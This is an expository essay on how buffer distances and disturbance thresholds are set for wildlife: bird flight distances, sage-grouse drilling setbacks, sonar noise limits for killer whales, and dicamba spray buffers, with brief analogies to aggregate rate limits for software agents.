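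The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Species and site together explained only 27 percent of the variation in flight distance. Of the 48 combinations of species and site, six had no observations and another ten had fewer than five, so the test could easily have missed a species that behaved differently in one place. Species also differ in how readily they get used to people, as Sutton, Weston and colleagues (2023) found in *A Bayesian optimal escape model reveals bird species differ in their capacity to habituate*. A species that is shyer than another at a quiet site might therefore be the bolder of the two at a busy site.

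Later data support part of the conclusion. Guay and colleagues used the AvianBuffer measurements to compare birds of the same species at sites at least 100 kilometres apart, and found a repeatability of 0.95, where 1 would mean that all the variation lay between species. But Weston and colleagues report that black swans fled from walkers at 149 metres in a quiet part of South Australia and at 3.6 metres beside the busy Melbourne lake. A species can therefore be consistently shyer or bolder than others while its flight distance varies fortyfold, and the width of a buffer depends on the actual distance.

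Husby (2025), in *Recommendations on How to Use Flight Initiation Distance Data in Birds*, argues for measuring the distance again at each site, using the kind of disturbance that people will cause there. He would use published distances only when new measurements are impossible. His concern is in effect distribution shift, since a distance measured in a city park may be far too short for a remote estuary.

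### Setting buffers for species without measurements

Scotland's nature agency often has to advise on species whose disturbance distances hardly anyone has measured. The review behind its guidance, Goodship and Furness's *Disturbance Distances Review* (2022), covers 65 species and lists 23 of them as data gaps. For 16 British species with few measurements, Goodship and Furness added data from 24 species in the same families that live in similar ways. For example, they used data on the bald eagle and the African fish eagle for the white-tailed eagle. Where measurements were still lacking, they relied on descriptions of how the birds react to people.

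Goodship and Furness suggest a range of buffer distances for most species. For whooper swans outside the breeding season, they list one whooper swan that fled at 155 metres and one tundra swan, used as a stand-in, that fled at 200 metres. They suggest a buffer of 200 to 600 metres, which is up to three times the longer of those distances. They explain that flight and alert distances are data, whereas a buffer also has to reflect policy decisions, for example about how important a population is.

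Buffers are not consistently wider for species with thinner evidence. The red-necked phalarope, for which there are no measurements, has a buffer of less than 50 metres, while the curlew, for which the evidence is robust, has a winter buffer of 200 to 650 metres. Goodship and Furness's review grades the evidence for each species, but the table in NatureScot's *Disturbance Distances in selected Scottish Bird Species*, the guidance that developers use, omits the grades and changes some of the distances. For white-fronted geese, it gives 200 to 600 metres instead of the review's 500 to 1,000.

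Because some uncertainty remains, NatureScot's default rule is that developers should use the upper end of the range. Anyone who wants to come closer must show that a shorter distance is sufficient, for instance because the activity is brief or the birds are used to people.

### The full curve of flight against distance

A manager who has only a single distance can't tell how many birds would flee if the buffer were a little narrower or wider. Husby therefore recommends graphing the share of birds that flee at each distance, which is a dose-response function with distance in place of exposure. He measured the flight distances of 1,075 flocks of waterbirds in Norway. For waders approached by a walker without a dog, the mean flight distance was just above 50 metres, but a walker who stayed 50 metres away would still scare off nearly 40 percent of them.

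At about 75 metres, the share of waders that flee falls to 20 percent. Moving the line from 50 to 75 metres would therefore roughly halve the number of disturbed flocks, but it would close 2.25 times as much ground around a roost. The distance at which 20 percent flee is 120 to 140 metres for diving ducks and mergansers, and 190 to 270 metres for swans, geese and dabbling ducks such as mallards. With the whole curve, managers can choose the share of birds they are willing to disturb. Husby thinks that share should be close to zero at sites that rare or red-listed species use.

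Each curve applies to one kind of disturbance. In Husby's data, dabbling ducks fled from a lone walker at a greater distance than from two people together, perhaps because hunters in the area usually go alone. Diving ducks fled from canoes and sailboats at a greater distance than from walkers.

Schlacher, Weston and colleagues (2013), in *Setback Distances as a Conservation Tool in Wildlife-Human Interactions*, varied speed as well as distance. On an island beach in Queensland, they drove a car past flocks of crested terns 60 times, at 5 or 25 metres and at 30 or 80 kilometres per hour. At 5 metres, about four passes in five made terns take flight, and slowing down made no significant difference. At 25 metres, terns took flight in 54 percent of the fast passes but in only one of the 18 slow ones. The samples were small, and although distance had a clear effect, the apparently greater benefit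 of slowing down at 25 metres than at 5 was not statistically significant.

Even slow passes at 25 metres typically made some terns shuffle away, and no combination of speed and distance prevented all responses. Schlacher and colleagues had earlier watched 144 encounters between vehicles and birds on two islands. Cars that stayed at least 25 metres away had made fewer birds fly off, so the researchers tested that distance. They also tested 5 metres because about three-quarters of the drivers had come closer than 25 metres, and the researchers doubted that people would keep to it. Buses run by accredited eco-tour companies were more likely than private cars to make birds fly off. A buffer protects birds only if people keep to it, and the researchers concluded that closing stretches of beach to vehicles would work better.

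### Birds that stay put

NatureScot points out that a bird's heart rate and stress hormones may rise before it shows any sign of alarm, so flight distance can miss harm to birds that stay. Weston and colleagues found few studies that had measured the distance at which these changes begin, but in those studies the changes began before the birds became alert. Alert distance can therefore miss some of the harm too.

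A bird may also stay because it needs to keep feeding. Goodship and Furness explain that in extreme cold, shorebirds let people come much closer because hunger has become a greater danger than a possible predator, even though disturbance may then harm them far more. An observer who measured flight distances in that weather would recommend a narrower buffer than the birds need.

Tolerance at busy sites is equally ambiguous. The swans at the Melbourne lake may have learned that walkers are harmless, or the shyer swans may have left and only the bold ones remained. When Weston and colleagues reviewed the evidence, they knew of no study that could distinguish between these explanations. If the shy birds have left, a buffer based on the remaining birds would allow people closer and might drive away the shyest of them. Some snipe may also never have flown, and the surveys would have missed them.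 Observers often walked past snipe that then took off less than five metres behind them.

One reply from researchers who use flight distances is that these distances broadly predict harm, because European species with long flight distances have had worse population trends than those with short ones. This supports giving shy species more room, but because it compares different species, it can't show whether the tolerant birds within a species are safe.

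Another way to allow for hidden harm is to choose data and percentiles that leave room for it. The AvianBuffer tool combines measurements from urban and rural areas so that bold city birds don't determine the result alone. Weston and colleagues suggest using the 95th percentile or the longest distance observed, because almost nothing is known about how much disturbance birds can tolerate. But they recognise that very wide buffers keep out the birdwatchers and visitors whose support conservation needs.

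Flight can also make harm look greater than it is, since a bird with plenty of food elsewhere may leave early and lose little. Husby cites research on oystercatchers that made up for 30 to 60 minutes of lost feeding by staying longer on the mussel beds. The studies he reviews differ widely on how much disturbance waders can tolerate. In one, ten forced flights a day raised the birds' daily energy use by 4.5 to 7.8 percent, which may be enough to threaten their survival. In another, researchers calculated that it would take 100 to 300 disturbances a day to cut feeding time by a tenth. The harm depends heavily on how many people come past, which a flight distance doesn't measure.

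Weston and colleagues and Hansen and colleagues therefore both regard a buffer as a hypothesis that managers should test once it is in place. The test has to measure breeding and survival as well as whether birds flee, because a population can decline even where people respect the buffer, as sage-grouse did near oil and gas wells.

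## Drilling buffers around sage-grouse breeding grounds

Greater sage-grouse are birds that live in the sagebrush of western North America. Every spring the males gather at breeding grounds called *leks*, where they fan their tails and inflate air sacs on their chests to attract females. Adult males return to the same lek each year, so biologists can count them there and track a population over decades. The United States had between 200,000 and 500,000 sage-grouse in 2021, about 80 percent fewer than in the 1960s, according to KSL's *Feds revise greater sage grouse plan, rekindling fight over declining species*.

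About half of the birds' remaining habitat is federal land, where companies buy leases to drill for oil and gas. When gas drilling spread in the early 2000s, federal leases prohibited development within 0.4 km (a quarter of a mile) of a lek. Protecting the birds with this buffer was harder than with one based on flight distances because a gas well, unlike a passing walker, stays for years and brings roads, pumps and power lines.

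### Leks that disappeared despite the rule

Walker, Naugle and Doherty (2007), in *Greater Sage-Grouse Population Response to Energy Development and Habitat Loss*, tested the rule in the Powder River Basin of Wyoming and Montana, where companies were rapidly drilling for natural gas in coal seams. They combined counts of males at leks with maps of habitat and infrastructure. Of the leks active in 1997 or later, 38 percent of the 26 inside gas fields were still active by 2004–2005, compared with 84 percent of the 250 outside. The leks that remained active in gas fields also had 46 percent fewer males than active leks elsewhere.

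Companies don't choose drilling sites at random, so some of this difference could come from the land itself. Walker and colleagues therefore analysed 110 leks and found that leks were more likely to persist if more of the land within 6.4 km was sagebrush. After they controlled for habitat, gas development within 0.8 km and within 3.2 km of a lek still had a negative effect. They concluded that the lease rule's distance of 0.4 km, an eighth of the larger distance, was inadequate to ensure that leks persist. Bans on drilling during the breeding season didn't solve the problem either, because the sagebrush was gone and the wells and roads remained after the season ended.

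Noise may be part of the explanation. *Conservation Buffer Distance Estimates for Greater Sage-Grouse* (Manier, Bowen and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which researchers played recordings at wild leks, at about the volume of a road or well 400 metres away. Attendance fell by 73 percent with intermittent road noise and 29 percent with continuous drilling noise. Noise alone from a well just outside the 0.4 km buffer could therefore reduce a lek's attendance.

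### From 0.4 to 8 kilometres

Manier and colleagues wrote their review for the US Geological Survey, at the Interior Department's request, to help land managers choose better buffer distances. For activities that disturb the land surface, they arrived at a radius of 5 to 8 km around each lek. They based this on how far from development other researchers had seen effects and on how much of the birds' nesting and other habitat use falls within a given distance of a lek.

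| Radius | Area of the circle | Birds' use of the area inside |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 km | 0.5 km² | The display ground and its edge |
| 1 km | 3.1 km² | 76% of males' movements in the breeding season (central Montana) |
| 5 km | 79 km² | 64% of nests in Wyoming, about 90% in Utah, about 95% in California and Nevada |
| 8 km | 201 km² | 90–95% of all habitat use (California and Nevada) |

Many managers had used a 1 km buffer, which came from a 1974 study that tracked males during the breeding season. The study reliably showed where males go in spring, but females nest much farther out, and both sexes depend on sagebrush all year. The even narrower 0.4 km rule protected the place where the birds were easy to see and count, but they nested and fed mostly outside it.

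Studies of harm found effects at similar distances but no clear distance at which they stopped. Leks were less likely to persist where there was more human activity within 5 km. In Wyoming, development reduced nesting at 5 to 10 km from a lek. Another study found that a single well pad within 2 km affected lek attendance immediately, while industrial development within 10 km affected it after a delay. Manier and colleagues acknowledge that the combined effect of development may extend well beyond 10 km, and they cite an estimate that indirect effects reach as far as 19 km.

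The buffer stops at 8 km because researchers in California and Nevada found diminishing returns beyond that distance when they compared the share of heavily used habitat a circle protects with the total area it closes. In the table, the first 8 km closes 201 km² and covers at least 90 percent of the birds' habitat use. Extending the radius to 10 km would close another 113 km² and add at most the remaining 10 percent, so each extra square kilometre would protect no more than about a fifth as much use as the average square kilometre within the first 8 km.

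This is a reasonable way to limit a buffer when nobody can find a distance at which harm stops, but it measures the habitat inside the circle, not how the birds fare. A well 9 km from a lek may still affect birds that nest 7 km from the lek. The upper limit also depends on how far the birds spread out. In Wyoming, where more than a third of nests lie beyond 5 km, returns might start to diminish farther out than in Nevada. Manier and colleagues describe their distances as an attempt to balance protection with other uses of the land and make no specific management recommendations.

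### Wide circles and local exceptions

A circle with an 8 km radius covers 400 times as much ground as one with a 0.4 km radius. The Bureau of Land Management's *Greater Sage-Grouse Rangewide Planning* (2025) lists more than 1,000 active leks in Idaho and applies to about 35,600 km² of public land there. A thousand circles of 0.4 km would cover about 500 km². At 8 km, they would cover about 201,000 km² if none overlapped, more than five times all the public land in the plan. The public land covered would actually be much less, because many circles would overlap or include private land. But 8 km buffers would still be too large to treat as small exceptions in an area otherwise open to drilling.

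Fitting the buffer to the local population is one way to reduce its cost. Manier and colleagues argue that no single distance suits the bird's whole range, which includes parts of 11 states and two Canadian provinces. Some populations move only a few kilometres between seasons, while others travel 20 to 30 km or more. The largest recorded home range, 2,975 km², is about 15 times the area of a circle with an 8 km radius. Terrain also matters, since power lines seem to affect leks at greater distances on the open Great Plains, perhaps because birds can see them from farther away. Birds also hit fences less often in rough country than on flat ground. Colorado's plan recommended a 6.4 km buffer, which Manier and colleagues thought might suit the state's populations well.

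A map of the sagebrush that the birds use could protect more of them than a circle of the same area, especially in winter, when they may be far from any lek. Such a map requires tracking data that many places lack, and managers may not know where all the leks are. Manier and colleagues therefore offer the 8 km circle as a practical tool where local information is missing. But if developers can get exceptions without providing that information, they can use local flexibility to narrow the buffer.

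### Harm that takes years to appear

Walker and colleagues found a delay between gas development and the disappearance of leks. Green, Aldridge and O'Donnell (2016), in *Investigating Impacts of Oil and Gas Development on Greater Sage-Grouse*, studied the delay over a longer period and a larger area. They compared counts of males at 614 Wyoming leks from 1984 to 2008 with the locations of 91,262 wells. They tried distances from 0.8 to 6.4 km and delays of one to four years. The density of wells within 6.4 km of a lek four years earlier best predicted changes in attendance.

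Four years is only a rough estimate of the delay. Green and colleagues tested delays only up to four years and distances only up to 6.4 km, so the strongest response could come later or extend farther. The estimated effect was also much the same for every delay, probably because a lek with many wells nearby in one year usually has many the next. But several earlier studies also supported a delay of about four years, and the birds' behaviour gives good reason to expect one.

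Adult males keep returning to their lek and adult females to their nesting areas, even after drilling starts. Young birds are more likely to avoid the wells, and females near the wells may raise fewer chicks. Males join the breeding population at two or three years old, so a shortage of young birds takes that long to show in the counts, as old males die and are not replaced.

Suppose a lek has 50 males. Each year 60 percent survive, and 20 young males normally replace those that die. Drilling halves the number of chicks that grow up, and males join the lek at age three. The count stays at 50 for the first two years, falls to 40 in the third and 34 in the fourth, and eventually settles at 25. A company that monitored the lek for only two years would report no effect, even though the drilling would eventually halve the count.

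Even the drop in the third year would be hard to recognise at a single lek. The variation that Green and colleagues' model left unexplained suggests that other factors would make attendance at a lek rise by more than 70 percent or fall by more than 40 percent in about one year out of three. A fall from 50 males to 40 is well within that range. Researchers can detect the effect only by comparing many leks over many years.

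If companies add 50 wells a year around a lek and each well takes four years to affect the count, about 200 wells at any time have yet to affect it. Stopping all drilling as soon as the count falls would not prevent the harm from those 200 wells. A wider buffer at the start could allow for this delay. So could slower drilling, because fewer wells would go in before their effects became visible.

### Many wells that each obey the rule

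A minimum distance limits how close each well comes to a lek, but not how many wells there are. Green and colleagues found that attendance was stable on average where there were no wells within 6.4 km, and fell faster as well density rose. At about four wells per square kilometre, their model predicts a decline of nearly 14 percent a year. That is about 515 wells within 6.4 km of the lek, of which the 0.4 km rule would remove two.

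The number of wells within 0.8 km, the shortest distance Green and colleagues tested, had almost no effect in their model. Walker and colleagues did find an effect at that distance, so nearby wells may still matter. But a rule that controls only the nearest wells leaves out most of the development that predicts decline.

One more well adds little to the hundreds already there, so each permit can look harmless when an agency considers it alone. The shared service has the same weakness if its cap applies to each agent separately, because ten agents that each stay below 700 requests per second can together send almost 7,000. Preventing this kind of harm requires a limit on the total as well as on each action.

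Wyoming introduced such a limit in 2008. In designated core areas, the state allows no more than 0.39 well pads per square kilometre near a lek, or about one per square mile. A pad can hold as many as 64 wells. Even with one well on each pad, Green and colleagues' model predicts a decline of about 1.4 percent a year, which would remove 30 percent of the males in 25 years. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from a decline of 11.5 percent a year to growth of 10 percent, so the data don't establish that the limit is too high.

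They don't establish a safe level of drilling either. Green and colleagues tried a curved relationship that could have revealed a density below which drilling didn't affect the birds, but it predicted the counts slightly less well than the simpler model. If harm rises steadily from the first well, the state still has to decide how much decline to accept, even when a study finds no statistically significant decline at low densities.

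### Federal plans in 2025 and 2026

The Bureau of Land Management adopted new sage-grouse plans for several western states in December 2025. According to the agency's *BLM finalizes updated Sage-Grouse plans that expand energy access*, the plans still protect key habitat across about 65 million acres (263,000 km²), but in some areas they open more land to development than the 2015 plans did.

Three conservation groups sued over the Montana and Wyoming plans in early 2026. Earthjustice's *Complaint*, which sets out their case, describes these limits on new oil and gas leases:

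| State | Priority habitat | General habitat |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | No surface development within 1 km of a lek | No surface development within 0.4 km of a lek |
| Montana | No surface development | No surface development within 1 km of an active lek |

Officials can waive or modify all of these limits. In Wyoming's general habitat, the buffer is the same 0.4 km that Walker and colleagues found inadequate in 2007, and in its priority habitat the buffer equals the older one based on the movements of males. The plans also limit cumulative harm by capping the share of priority habitat that development may disturb at 3 to 5 percent, again with exceptions. The plaintiffs argue that the science supports a cap of 1 to 2.5 percent.

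A company can also avoid the surface limits by drilling sideways into federal gas from neighbouring private land, where the bureau says the limits don't apply. The 2015 plans reduced this problem by requiring the bureau to give priority to leasing outside sage-grouse habitat, but the new plans drop that requirement. The bureau also abandoned a proposal for stricter protection of about 4 million acres after several states objected, though it continued to defend the science behind it.

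Supporters of Wyoming's plan point to the state's core-area strategy, which remains in force. According to WyoFile, they argue that removing a ban on surface development won't necessarily bring in drilling rigs, since officials can still impose a ban where it is the best way to protect grouse. The outcome therefore depends on how officials use their discretion. Under the 2015 plans, a fall in bird numbers or habitat beyond a set level was supposed to trigger a response. The bureau's monitoring found that 42 population triggers and 16 habitat triggers had tripped by 2020, but Earthjustice notes that, with two exceptions, the monitoring report identified no specific response.

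The courts have not settled which rules will last. In June 2026, a court struck down oil and gas lease sales in a ruling that affects thousands of leases across the Great Plains (Farah, 2026, *Court nixes oil and gas lease sales in sage grouse country*). The court delayed the ruling's effect so the government could appeal. An oil industry group and the state of Wyoming have asked another court to affirm the new Wyoming plan. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Legal Intervention Seeks to Defend Sage Grouse from Oil Industry Lawsuit* (2026) announced in October that two conservation groups had asked to join that case and have it dismissed.

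## Sonar noise limits for killer whales

The US Marine Mammal Protection Act bans harassing whales, dolphins and seals as well as killing them, so government agencies must estimate how many animals a noisy project, such as a search for oil with air guns, will disturb. Sound travels so far underwater that a ship can rarely stay out of earshot of every whale, whereas oil companies can keep wells away from a sage-grouse mating ground. The number of whales that hear the ship and respond therefore matters more than the distance to the nearest one.

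Most of these estimates depend on a single noise level. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Summary of Recommended Marine Mammal Protection Act Acoustic Thresholds* (2025) gives 120 decibels for continuous sounds such as drilling and 160 decibels for impulsive or intermittent ones such as air guns and scientific sonar. Assessors count an animal as disturbed if the sound reaching it is above the limit, and as unaffected if it is below.

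The decibel scale is logarithmic, so an increase of 20 decibels multiplies a sound's pressure by ten and its intensity by a hundred. Underwater decibels use a different reference pressure from decibels in air, so the two aren't comparable.

The 120-decibel limit comes from a 1984 study of migrating gray whales, half of which avoided continuous industrial noise at that level. Tyack and Thomas (2019) showed in *Using dose–response functions to improve calculations of the impact of anthropogenic noise* that a limit set at the median can be far from a fair compromise, because the number of whales that respond below it can differ greatly from the number that tolerate more noise.

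### A curve from eight experiments

Tyack and Thomas used a dose-response function for killer whales from Miller, Antunes and colleagues (2014), *Dose-response relationships for the onset of avoidance of sonar*. Off northern Norway, Miller and colleagues attached recording tags to six whales in four groups, then approached them with a ship towing a naval sonar. The sonar sent a one-second pulse every 20 seconds, and the pulses grew louder over the first ten minutes. The researchers used the whales' speed and course to judge when the whales began to avoid the ship.

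The whales avoided the sonar in six of the eight exposures, starting at levels between 94 and 164 decibels, when the ship was 0.7 to 8.9 km away. The same whales could respond very differently from one exposure to the next. One group turned away at 94 decibels in each of its first two exposures, but not until 164 decibels in its third. Another group did not avoid the sonar in its first two exposures, which reached 142 and 166 decibels, but responded at 133 decibels in its third.

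To fit a curve to so few data, Miller and colleagues assumed that no whale responds below 60 decibels and that every whale responds at 200. In their model, harm thresholds can vary between whales and between exposures of the same whale. On the resulting curve, the chance of avoidance is 10 percent at 100 decibels, 26 percent at 120, 50 percent at 141 and 74 percent at 160.

### From 23 whales to 6,437

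Tyack and Thomas imagined a sonar that produces 210 decibels at a distance of one metre. They calculated the level at *r* metres as

level = 210 − 20 log₁₀(*r*) − 0.000185*r*

The second term is the loss as sound spreads out in all directions, and the third is the loss as seawater absorbs it. At 2,700 metres these losses are 68.6 and 0.5 decibels, which leaves 141 decibels, the level at which half the whales respond.

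They also assumed one whale per square kilometre. A circle with a radius of 2.7 km then contains π × 2.7² ≈ 23 whales, so a regulator who set the limit at the median would report 23 disturbed whales.

For a more accurate count, Tyack and Thomas divided the sea around the sonar into 10,000 rings, each 24 metres wide, out to 240 km. They multiplied the number of whales in each ring by the chance that a whale there would respond. The innermost ring gives 0.0018 whales × 95 percent = 0.0017 responses. In the second ring the chance falls to 90 percent, but the ring has three times the area, so it gives 0.0049 responses. The total is 6,437 whales, 280 times the first estimate.

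The table groups the rings into wider bands, with approximate figures calculated from the same formula and Miller and colleagues' curve.

| Distance from the sonar | Whales | Average chance of response | Whales that respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2.7 km | 23 | 56% | 13 |
| 2.7–10 km | 290 | 40% | 115 |
| 10–45 km | 6,100 | 21% | 1,300 |
| 45–100 km | 25,000 | 10% | 2,400 |
| 100–240 km | 150,000 | under 2% | 2,600 |

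The median limit slightly overestimates the number of whales that respond close to the sonar, giving 23 when only about 13 do, but it leaves out more than 6,400 that respond farther away. The chance of a response falls from 50 percent at 2.7 km to 10 percent at 71 km, while the area of the circle grows almost 700 times because area increases with the square of the distance. The most sensitive tenth of the whales within 71 km would alone account for 1,584 responses.

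A density of one killer whale per square kilometre is unrealistically high, but it doesn't affect the ratio of 280, since doubling the density would double both counts.

The size of the undercount depends on how much harm thresholds vary. If seawater absorbed no sound, a whale 20 decibels more sensitive than the median would respond at ten times the distance, and therefore over a hundred times the area. A whale 20 decibels less sensitive would reduce the total by no more than the area over which a median whale responds. If thresholds followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 decibels, the correct count would be about twice the median rule's. With a standard deviation of 10, it would be about 14 times as high. For these killer whales the standard deviation is about 30 decibels, and without absorption the correct count would be far higher still.

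The same arithmetic applies to an agent that uses many online services at once. If it creates a 50 percent risk of failure at each of 20 services and a 2 percent risk at each of another 10,000, it should expect 10 failures in the first group and 200 in the second. A rule that counted only services with at least a 50 percent risk would miss 200 of the 210 expected failures.

### A single range that gives the right total

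Some regulators prefer a single number because it is simpler to apply than a curve. Tyack and Thomas show how to choose one that gives the correct total of whales that respond. They find the distance at which the number of whales that respond farther out equals the number that don't respond closer in. The number of whales within that distance then equals the total number that respond.

At one whale per square kilometre, 6,437 whales occupy a circle of 6,437 km², which has a radius of √(6,437/π) = 45.3 km. Tyack and Thomas call this radius the *effective response range*. The sound level there is about 109 decibels, 32 decibels below the median.

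Counting every whale within 45.3 km gives a regulator the correct total number of responding whales, but most of the whales counted don't respond. Only about 1,400 whales within that range respond, while about 5,000 respond beyond it. The range would therefore work poorly as a buffer. Keeping all whales out of it would prevent only about a fifth of the responses, and preventing half would take a radius of roughly 85 km. A whale just outside 45.3 km still has about a 16 percent chance of responding.

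The range also applies only to this sonar in these waters. A louder sonar, or a sea where sound fades more slowly, would change both the range and the noise level that corresponds to it.

Regulators also use noise levels to set shutdown zones, where a ship must turn off its equipment if someone sights an animal. Tyack and Thomas point out that if a zone ends where the noise falls to the median level for hearing damage, it protects only the less sensitive half of the population. How many whales a limit should protect depends on its purpose. Norwegian whale-watching companies complained that naval exercises drove killer whales away, and they might be satisfied if half the whales stayed. The killer whales of Puget Sound are endangered, and Tyack and Thomas think regulators would be unlikely to accept a limit that let noise affect half of them.

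### How uncertain the total is

Tyack and Thomas drew 1,000 curves that were plausible given the eight exposures and recalculated the total number of whales for each. The 95 percent interval runs from 733 to 20,111 whales, a 27-fold range. Much of this width reflects ignorance, whereas the gradual slope of the curve mainly reflects variability.

Even a total of 733 whales is 32 times the 23 that the median limit gives, so the main finding doesn't depend on a precise total. A different curve would also move the median, but the limit would still undercount at both ends of the range Miller and colleagues give. At the least sensitive end, half the whales respond only at about 164 decibels, roughly 200 metres from the sonar. A median limit would then count no whales, while the full sum gives 548. At the most sensitive end, half respond at about 115 decibels, 29 km away, and the limit would count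 about 2,600 whales out of 20,541.

The interval covers only uncertainty about the curve. The number of whales in the area is often just as poorly known, so Tyack and Thomas recommend drawing both the number and the curve at random, many thousands of times, to get a range for the total. US regulators already allow for this kind of uncertainty by using the 20th percentile of the population estimate when they limit deaths of marine mammals. One assessment of seismic surveys gave no intervals for disturbance on the grounds that they would imply more certainty than existed, but a single number without an interval implies even more certainty.

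*Assessing the Role of Sampling Uncertainty When Predicting Behavioral Responses* (2021) describes simulations of beaked whales near naval sonar, with samples of 5 to 30 animals. Larger samples made the curves much more certain, but in most of the simulated conditions the curves still underestimated the area that the sonar affected.

### Whether distant whales respond

Tyack and Thomas's total depends heavily on whales that nobody has tested. About 98 percent of them are more than 8.9 km from the sonar, farther than any whale that responded in the experiments. The two responses at 94 decibels strongly influenced the lower part of the curve, and both happened within 9 km of the ship, early in the session while the sonar was still quiet. In Tyack and Thomas's example, the sound falls to 94 decibels only at about 91 km. The calculation assumes that a whale 91 km from a loud sonar reacts to the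 faint sound as it would to an equally faint sound from a nearby ship.

Miller and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of loudness and distance, and they expected whales to avoid a distant source less than a close one at the same level. They also advised setting the chance of a response to zero where whales can't hear the sonar. At 1 kHz, the lowest frequency they used, killer whales may hear nothing below about 101 decibels. That cut-off would reduce the total in Tyack and Thomas's example to about 2,400 whales, still 100 times the count from the median limit.

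The US Navy has used dose-response functions for more than a decade to estimate the effects of its sonar, but in 2017 it added cut-off distances beyond which it set the chance of a response to zero. The Marine Mammal Commission, an independent federal agency, objected that the cut-offs contradicted the data used to build the functions. Tyack and Thomas agreed, and cited a study in which Cuvier's beaked whales changed their diving when sonar was as far as 100 km away, twice the Navy's 50 km cut-off for beaked whales at the time.

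*Criteria and Thresholds for U.S. Navy Acoustic and Explosive Effects Analysis* (Accomando, Finneran and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Navy's current criteria, which use a cut-off of 15 km for most toothed whales, including killer whales. Beyond that distance, the Navy counts responses only from animals exposed to more than 168 decibels, the level at which half the animals respond, according to the Navy's own curve. In Tyack and Thomas's example, the sound has dropped to 124 decibels at 15 km, so the count would stop there. Even with Miller and colleagues' more sensitive curve, the cut-off would reduce the total from 6,437 whales to about 250.

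Only 21 of the 196 exposures in Accomando and colleagues' data took place at 10 km or more. In 19 of those the animal didn't respond, in one it changed its calls slightly, and in one it strongly avoided the sonar for a time. They also cite a beaked whale that reacted to simulated sonar nearby but not to real sonar far away, although the levels were similar.

This is reasonable evidence that distance matters, and the total of 6,437 may well be too high. But 21 exposures are too few to show that the chance of a response is close to zero. If one distant animal in ten responded strongly, a sample of 21 would still include at most one such response about 36 percent of the time. Even if only 1 percent of the 25,000 whales between 45 and 100 km responded, that band alone would add 250 whales.

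### Context and loudness

Ellison and colleagues questioned in 2012 whether a dose-response function makes sense for faint sounds. They argued that loudness predicts responses well only at high levels, and that at low levels responses depend more on what the animal is doing, whether it knows the sound and how close the source is.

In Miller and colleagues' model, harm thresholds varied more between exposures of the same whale (a standard deviation of 26 decibels) than between whales (16 decibels). A whale that tolerates sonar one day may flee from it the next, so regulators can't solve the problem by finding and protecting the most sensitive whales.

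Tyack and Thomas reply that regulators can't predict how many animals a project will affect if their method ignores exposure. Banning a sound wherever a breeding population might hear it could extend the ban for hundreds of kilometres, because some low-frequency sources are audible that far away. Researchers can add the effects of distance or behaviour to the calculation once they have measured them. The same calculation applies even if a whale's response depends on context. If 2 percent of distant whales are in a situation in which they would respond, a regulator who can't tell which ones still has to count 2 percent of a very large number.

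The Navy's new curves partly adopt Ellison's view, with one section for responses that depend on context and another for those that depend on loudness. The Marine Mammal Commission (2025) considers this method reasonable but doubts the data. The curve for most toothed whales is based on data from 68 animals, but 30 of them were captive bottlenose dolphins, and the Navy treated their milder responses as no response. The Commission argues that this made the curve less sensitive at low noise levels. It also found that the Navy had revised the noise levels for four of the six killer whale responses, and questioned whether the curve used the correct figures.

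The Navy's description of those whales also conflicts with Miller and colleagues' account. Accomando and colleagues say that killer whales' responses at low levels may not apply widely because they occurred in a closed fjord with a calf present. Miller and colleagues report that the group in the fjord responded at 133 decibels, and that both responses at 94 decibels came from a different group found offshore.

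Choices like these can affect permits for years. For example, the National Marine Fisheries Service's current rule for military training off Hawaii and California runs until December 2032.

### Evidence from porpoises

Harbour porpoises are a better test of whether loudness still predicts responses at long distances, because researchers have studied them both in captivity and in the wild. *Behavioral reactions of harbor porpoises to impact pile driving noise* (Tougaard, 2025) reviewed seven studies, most of them about hammering wind turbine foundations into the seabed. It adjusted the noise levels for porpoise hearing, which is poor at low frequencies, and estimated that porpoises begin to respond at 95 to 115 adjusted decibels.

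Captive porpoises a few metres from a loudspeaker and wild ones tens of kilometres from a building site responded at similar noise levels. Tougaard found no sign that distance itself weakened the response, at least up to 20 or 30 km. This is evidence against assuming that toothed whales in general ignore distant noise, but it doesn't establish how killer whales respond to distant sonar. Porpoises are unusually sensitive, and the Navy gives them a longer cut-off distance of 40 km. Killer whales also respond less consistently. Tougaard estimates that they respond to sounds anywhere from 5 to 75 decibels above the faintest they can hear, compared with 45 to 65 for porpoises.

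Tougaard accepts Tyack and Thomas's criticism of single limits but sees a use for them until someone derives a reliable curve. Denmark uses 103 adjusted decibels, a figure from a study of seven German wind farms. The resulting counts of disturbed animals may be too low, but developers can still use them to compare plans, for instance with and without a curtain of air bubbles to muffle the hammering, if the counts are too low by a similar proportion under each plan. The counts are less useful when regulators need the number itself to decide whether a population can bear the disturbance.

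The US limits for other noise sources still produce such numbers. If a scientific sonar were as loud as the one in Tyack and Thomas's example, its sound would fall to the 160-decibel limit about 314 metres away. At one whale per square kilometre, the expected number of whales within that distance would be 0.3.

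## Spray buffers for the herbicide dicamba

Dicamba is a herbicide that kills broadleaf weeds by imitating a plant hormone, and it can keep moving off a field for days after a farmer sprays it. It also injures ordinary cotton and soybeans, so farmers who grew those crops could use it only before planting or around harvest. In 2015 the US Department of Agriculture cleared genetically modified varieties that tolerate dicamba, and in late 2016 the EPA approved three dicamba products that farmers could spray over these varieties as they grew. Many farmers wanted the products because Palmer amaranth, a weed that can grow three inches a day, had become resistant to other herbicides.

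Their neighbours' plants were not dicamba-tolerant. Low concentrations make the leaves of ordinary soybeans curl into cups. *Status of Over-the-Top Dicamba* (Tindall, Becker and colleagues, 2021), a review by EPA staff, cites a trial in which a five-hundredth of the field dose reduced the yield of sweet potatoes.

Dicamba reaches these plants by two main routes. During spraying, wind can carry small droplets off the field (drift). Later, dicamba on the crop can turn to vapour, which can move through the air for several days, according to EPA's *Registration of Dicamba for Use on Dicamba-Tolerant Crops*. The farmer can check the wind before spraying, but its direction may change over those days. An unsprayed strip along the downwind edge of a field therefore helps against drift but may leave neighbours on the other sides exposed to vapour.

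### Wider buffers after a court ruling

In 2017, the first season of legal spraying over the crop, state agriculture departments received more than 2,700 official complaints of damage, covering an estimated 3.6 million acres (14,600 km²) of soybeans, about 4 percent of the national crop. EPA tightened the rules, and its 2018 approvals required a downwind buffer of 110 feet. The buffer lies inside the treated field, so the farmer cannot use dicamba to control weeds on that strip.

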